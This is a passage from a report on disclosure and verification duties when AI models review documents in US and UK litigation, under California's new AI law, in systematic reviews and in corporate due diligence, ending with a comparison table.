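The main argument for compelling disclosure of error rates is that only the producing party can measure them. Disclosure might also have exposed some past failures much sooner. If the insurers in *Walgreen* had been required to share their estimate of how many responsive documents they held, Walgreens could have seen the shortfall in August 2022 without documents from another case. Agreed sample counts did expose United's error in the airline litigation.

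Sharing figures also takes little extra work once a party has calculated them. At the pace of the human team in the Redgrave study, reading a sample of 2,400 documents would take about 78 hours, but a careful party would do a check like this anyway. The number of responsive documents in a sample reveals much less about a lawyer's thinking than a prompt does.

Opponents of compelled disclosure worry that each figure will start another dispute. A party that learns the elusion rate will want to know who read the sample, whether they knew the model's labels and how they handled borderline documents. These are good questions, but answering them takes time, and a party with a weak case could use them to wear down its opponent. Opponents also object to sharing a sample of non-responsive documents, because it may contain confidential information unrelated to the lawsuit.

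Figures that parties are compelled to disclose may also be unreliable, as the inflated elusion tests in the Irish insurance case suggest. A lawyer who expects to hand over the result has another reason to read the sample generously, or to test no more than the court requires.

Defenders of the *Schulte* approach can also say that parties who used human reviewers rarely had to disclose error rates. The New York Law Journal takes this view, describing the ruling as applying the same established rules to a new tool. That consistency is attractive, but it would be equally consistent to ask for error rates from both human and AI review, and the Redgrave study showed how much human reviewers can miss without knowing it.

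A limited duty to disclose would probably provide most of the benefit. The producing party would report the size of each pile, including the documents that search terms had removed, and the number of responsive documents a blind reader found in a sample from each. The other side could estimate recall from these counts. Prompts, rationales and the documents could stay private unless recall was poor. Courts can order this in a particular case, but no federal rule requires it.

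### Britain and California

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal considered AI review in *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), a class action over Facebook's collection of data about what its users do outside Facebook. The tribunal called technology "a curse and a cure", according to Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure*. Technology has multiplied the documents that parties may have to disclose, but it may also make reading them faster and cheaper.

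According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI review. It did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate, provided that it assists human reviewers and the parties check it rigorously. But it doubted whether tools based on language models could handle a case this complex. The tribunal's approval would therefore not cover a plan like LinkedIn's, in which the model makes the final decision and people see only samples.

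English courts have a different default for older TAR. According to TransPerfect Legal, a practice direction requires parties in cases with large volumes of documents to use TAR or be ready to explain why they have not. A party that wants people to read every document may therefore have to explain more than one that uses software.

California will soon have a stricter disclosure rule than the federal courts. From 1 January 2027, Senate Bill 574 will require lawyers to disclose to the court their use of generative AI for documents they submit. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) notes that the law doesn't specify what form the disclosure must take or how much AI involvement triggers it.

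As worded, this duty seems to cover court filings but not productions, because litigants send productions to the other side, not to the court. A lawyer could therefore use a model to label 200,000 documents without telling the judge, but might have to disclose AI use if a motion relies on a summary the model wrote. Courts have not yet decided which uses of AI the duty covers.

The law also requires a lawyer responsible for a filing to personally verify every citation in it. Arnold & Porter reads this as covering all citations, whatever their source. If that includes citations to evidence, a lawyer who builds a motion on an AI-written chronology will have to open each cited document. This should expose invented facts, but it won't reveal an important email that the chronology left out.

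Lawyers who use generative AI for any legal work also have a separate duty to take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors. This duty may do more than disclosure to address omissions. In a large document review, reading a random sample of the documents the AI excluded would be an obvious way to comply, although the law does not prescribe a method.

### What review authors must report

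In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, issued a joint position statement on AI. Under it, authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain responsible for the result and must keep the work under human oversight.

The duty to disclose depends on what the model does. Authors must fully report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how likely it is to be biased. They should name the tool and its version, explain what they used it for and justify relying on it. Requiring full reporting for these uses is sensible because a model that screens abstracts can wrongly exclude a relevant trial, a risk that doesn't arise when a model only corrects spelling.

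The statement supports the RAISE guidance, whose March 2026 update sorts uses of AI into five categories. Screening fits best in the category that requires a team to evaluate the tool within its own review, because a person who verifies only the output cannot see which studies are missing. Cochrane's CESAR study should help show how much these evaluations need to catch.

PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting checklist for systematic reviews, already has a place to report how many records automation tools marked as ineligible. The number goes in the flow diagram, which shows how the team got from the search results to the included studies. If a team excluded 5,000 records and software alone rejected 4,200 of them, a reader can see that nobody checked those 4,200.

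The reader of a systematic review can investigate it without anyone's permission, unlike a litigant's opponent. Repeating the search and screening is laborious, but authors could make checking much easier by publishing a list of rejected records with the model's decision on each. A critic could then sample the list in an afternoon instead of rebuilding it first.

Publishers have few ways to enforce these rules, because an editor cannot easily tell that a model screened the abstracts unless the authors say so. Scotti and colleagues counted many reviews that left their use of machine learning unclear, which suggests that this problem matters.

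### What deal lawyers owe clients and insurers

In a deal, no judge, opposing party or journal editor can demand an account of how the documents were read. For US lawyers, the closest thing to a general standard is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It interprets the association's model rules of professional conduct and is not itself binding.

The opinion discusses an example very close to due diligence. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The principle is practical, but the test could easily be too small. A lawyer who checked 30 contracts and found no errors could still be using a tool that gets 10% of them wrong. Results from an earlier deal may also be a poor guide to the next one, so it would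 be safer to test a random sample from the current data room.

Under the same opinion, lawyers do not have to tell clients about every use of AI. They must answer honestly if the client asks, and follow any terms in the engagement agreement or the client's guidelines. They should also consult the client when the model's output will influence a significant decision in the matter. Before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from user input, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

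It is unclear how this applies to an ordinary diligence report. Buying a company is a significant decision, and the report informs it. But a firm could argue that the model only found clauses and that lawyers reached all the conclusions. This argument is weakest for contracts in which the model found nothing, because lawyers may not have reached any conclusion about them.

Diligence reports usually have a section on scope, which might explain that the lawyers read only contracts above a certain value. The lawyers could also state there, for example, that they read 300 contracts in full and that only a model read the other 4,000. The client could then decide whether to pay for more reading or ask the seller for stronger promises.

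The seller may have an interest too, because the confidentiality agreement normally limits who can see the data room. The *Airbnb v. Tillman* ruling on giving an AI agent access to files concerned a court order, but a seller could make a similar argument about a contract. In deals as well as lawsuits, California's new law will also forbid lawyers to enter nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless only they and authorised people bound to confidentiality can access it.

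Many buyers also take out warranty insurance, which pays if the seller's statements about the company turn out to be false. Before covering a deal, the insurer typically reads the buyer's diligence reports and questions the buyer's advisers. It may exclude subjects the buyer did not investigate properly, and normally excludes problems the buyer's deal team already knew about.

Both exclusions become harder to apply when a model did the reading. An insurer might accept a model's review with sampled checks as proper diligence, or it might decide that nobody had investigated the contracts that only the model read. If the model copied a damaging clause into a spreadsheet that no one opened, the parties could also dispute whether the buyer "knew" of it. The buyer would be in a stronger position if the policy counted only what named people actually knew, rather than everything in the buyer's files.

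No standard policy wording or public ruling appears to address either question. A buyer can reduce the risk by telling the insurer before signing which documents only a model read, though the insurer may respond by adding an exclusion. A buyer that says nothing may not learn the insurer's position until it makes a claim.

The table compares the positions as of early December 2026.

| Setting | Who must be told | What they learn | When | Who can inspect the unread material |
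|---|---|---|---|---|
| US discovery, basic protocol (*Schulte*) | The other side | That the party will use TAR or AI | At the start of the review | The producing party |
| US discovery, detailed protocol (*Cerebras*) | The other side | Model, prompts, recall and elusion | Before and during the review | The producing party, and in part the other side |
| California court filings from 2027 | The court | That the lawyer used generative AI | Probably with the filing | The new duty gives no one access |
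| Systematic reviews | Editors and readers | Tool, version, purpose and justification | On publication | Anyone who can repeat the search |
| Deals | The client, in some circumstances | Depends on the engagement and the decision | Unsettled | The buyer's team, and others with access to the data room |
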